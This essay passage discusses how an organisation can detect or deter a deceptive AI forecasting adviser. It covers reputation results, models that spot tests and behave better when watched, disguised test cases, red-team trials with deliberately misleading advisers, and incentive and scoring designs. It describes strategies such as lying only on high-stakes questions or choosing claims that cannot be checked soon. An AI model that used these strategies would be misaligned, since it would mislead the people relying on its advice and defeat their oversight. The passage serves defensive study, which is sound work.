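Mathevet and colleagues find that in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a strategic sender with a very high reputation lies with certainty, and people still believe what it says. In their computations, senders with better reputations are nearly always less honest. The result assumes that the sender cares only about what people do, so it doesn't show that accurate advisers in general are dangerous. But a principal that relaxes its checks because an adviser has an outstanding record may be doing so at the wrong time.

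Some lies leave no evidence. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies senders who want people to make the wrong choice and whose messages could plausibly have come from an honest sender in a different situation. For example, the payment company may not know whether its adviser is honest and rebuilding is wise, or its adviser is deceptive and rebuilding is foolish. If the adviser would say the same things in either case, hearing more from it won't help the company tell which is true. In the paper's model, letting people check the facts doesn't limit this kind of deception, but the sender's concern for its reputation can.

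### Advisers that recognise a test

A deceptive adviser that can tell which questions are tests needs to be honest only on those. Developers and outside researchers have reported that recent language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they think someone is testing them. Most of this evidence concerns breaking rules or giving harmful help, not forecasting. It weakens the assumption that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards, but it doesn't show that any model lies only when a decision is important.

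The company can still learn something if the adviser sometimes mistakes a test for a real decision. It could present disguised cases from other firms, whose outcomes the company knows but the adviser doesn't. Suppose a deceptive adviser takes 5% of these cases for real opportunities and tells an obvious lie each time. The company would then have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one lie in 60 cases. If the adviser always recognizes the tests, adding more cases won't expose it.

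### Practising on advisers built to mislead

Another approach is to test whether people could detect deception if it happened. One proposal uses medium-range forecasts to study how to make long-range ones. Developers can't train a model on outcomes many years away, so they have to rely on human feedback. People therefore need to know which kinds of arguments and which ways of working with an AI system lead to accurate forecasts, and they can learn this from questions that resolve sooner.

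The proposal includes two kinds of study. In one, people and AI systems try to forecast as accurately as they can. In the other, a red team makes the AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers measure whether people notice or end up with terrible forecasts. If people are fooled, they should assume that a deceptive AI system could also fool them about the distant future, and probably about short-term questions in rare, recognisably important situations.

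The payment company could try a small version by giving its managers 100 questions about software projects at other firms, all due to resolve within six months. For a random half of the questions, the company would secretly instruct the adviser to push the managers towards the wrong answer while sounding reasonable. The managers would state a probability before and after reading the advice and say whether they thought it was honest. The company could then test whether a second adviser, or a list of success rates from similar projects, protected them from being misled.

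Carro and colleagues' experiment suggests that people might do badly, since participants who questioned a single AI adviser couldn't tell when it was defending a false statement. But those participants knew little about the topics, and the managers would know more about software.

The lessons that people can understand are the most likely to carry over to long-range questions. For example, "arguments from analogy usually fail" might hold for a forecast about 2040, but a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody understands might not work for that forecast.

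A bad result from such a trial is more informative than a good one. If a current model deceives the managers, they are clearly vulnerable, but even if they detect its deception, a more capable system might still deceive them, and so might one whose deception nobody designed. Lying may also be easier on long-range questions, because the managers have less evidence to check the adviser's claims against.

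### Making lies cost more than they earn

The company can reduce the temptation to lie by making important questions look like ordinary ones. Suppose a lie about the rebuild would earn the developer $300,000, and each lie has a 20% chance of ending a relationship worth $190,000. If the adviser can recognise the question, lying gains $300,000 at an expected cost of $38,000. If the adviser can't distinguish it from 199 others that offer no reward for lying, a lie about any one of the 200 gains an average of $1,500 at the same expected cost.

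Important questions are hard to disguise, however, because an adviser needs details of the payment system to forecast well, and those details may reveal what the company is deciding. The company can at least use the same format for every question, withhold the amount of money involved when it doesn't affect the forecast, and avoid saying which answers it will act on, though the adviser will probably still recognise an unprecedented decision.

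Independent advisers help if they would not all lie in the same direction. If each of two advisers has a 10% chance of being deceptive and the two are unrelated, the chance that both are is 1%. If they are copies of one model, it is close to 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, which is possible for different models trained on similar data, the chance is 5.5%. When advisers disagree, the company knows where to investigate, though not which adviser is lying. Zero-sum scoring would also give an adviser that cares about its score a reason to expose its rival's mistakes.

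The company can also ask for near-term forecasts that the important advice implies. Suppose the adviser recommends rebuilding because the old database causes most of the outages, when it knows this is false. The company asks for the chance that engineers will trace at least half of next week's downtime to the database. To support its story, the adviser says 80%, although the true chance is 30%. Each week, the evidence favours 30% over 80% by an average of

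0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58

on the log score. Odds of 20 to 1 take a total of 3.0, or about five weeks if the weeks are independent. An adviser that instead gives an honest 30% undermines its own argument for rebuilding.

A careful but dishonest adviser would lie about something that can't be checked soon, for example by claiming that a new supplier is very unlikely to raise its prices after 2029. A company considering that supplier can ask the adviser which events in the next few months would change its recommendation. If there are none, even an excellent record on other questions gives little reason to believe the claim, and the company should look for other evidence, such as the supplier's past contracts.

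Dividing a decision into stages can protect the company when evidence is scarce. Suppose the developer would earn $30,000 from each of ten stages of the rebuild, and each false recommendation still had a 20% chance of being discovered. A single lie would then cost the developer an expected $38,000 in future business, more than the $30,000 it would gain. This works only if the company is free to stop after any stage. If the first contract committed it to the whole project, the full $300,000 would again depend on one recommendation.
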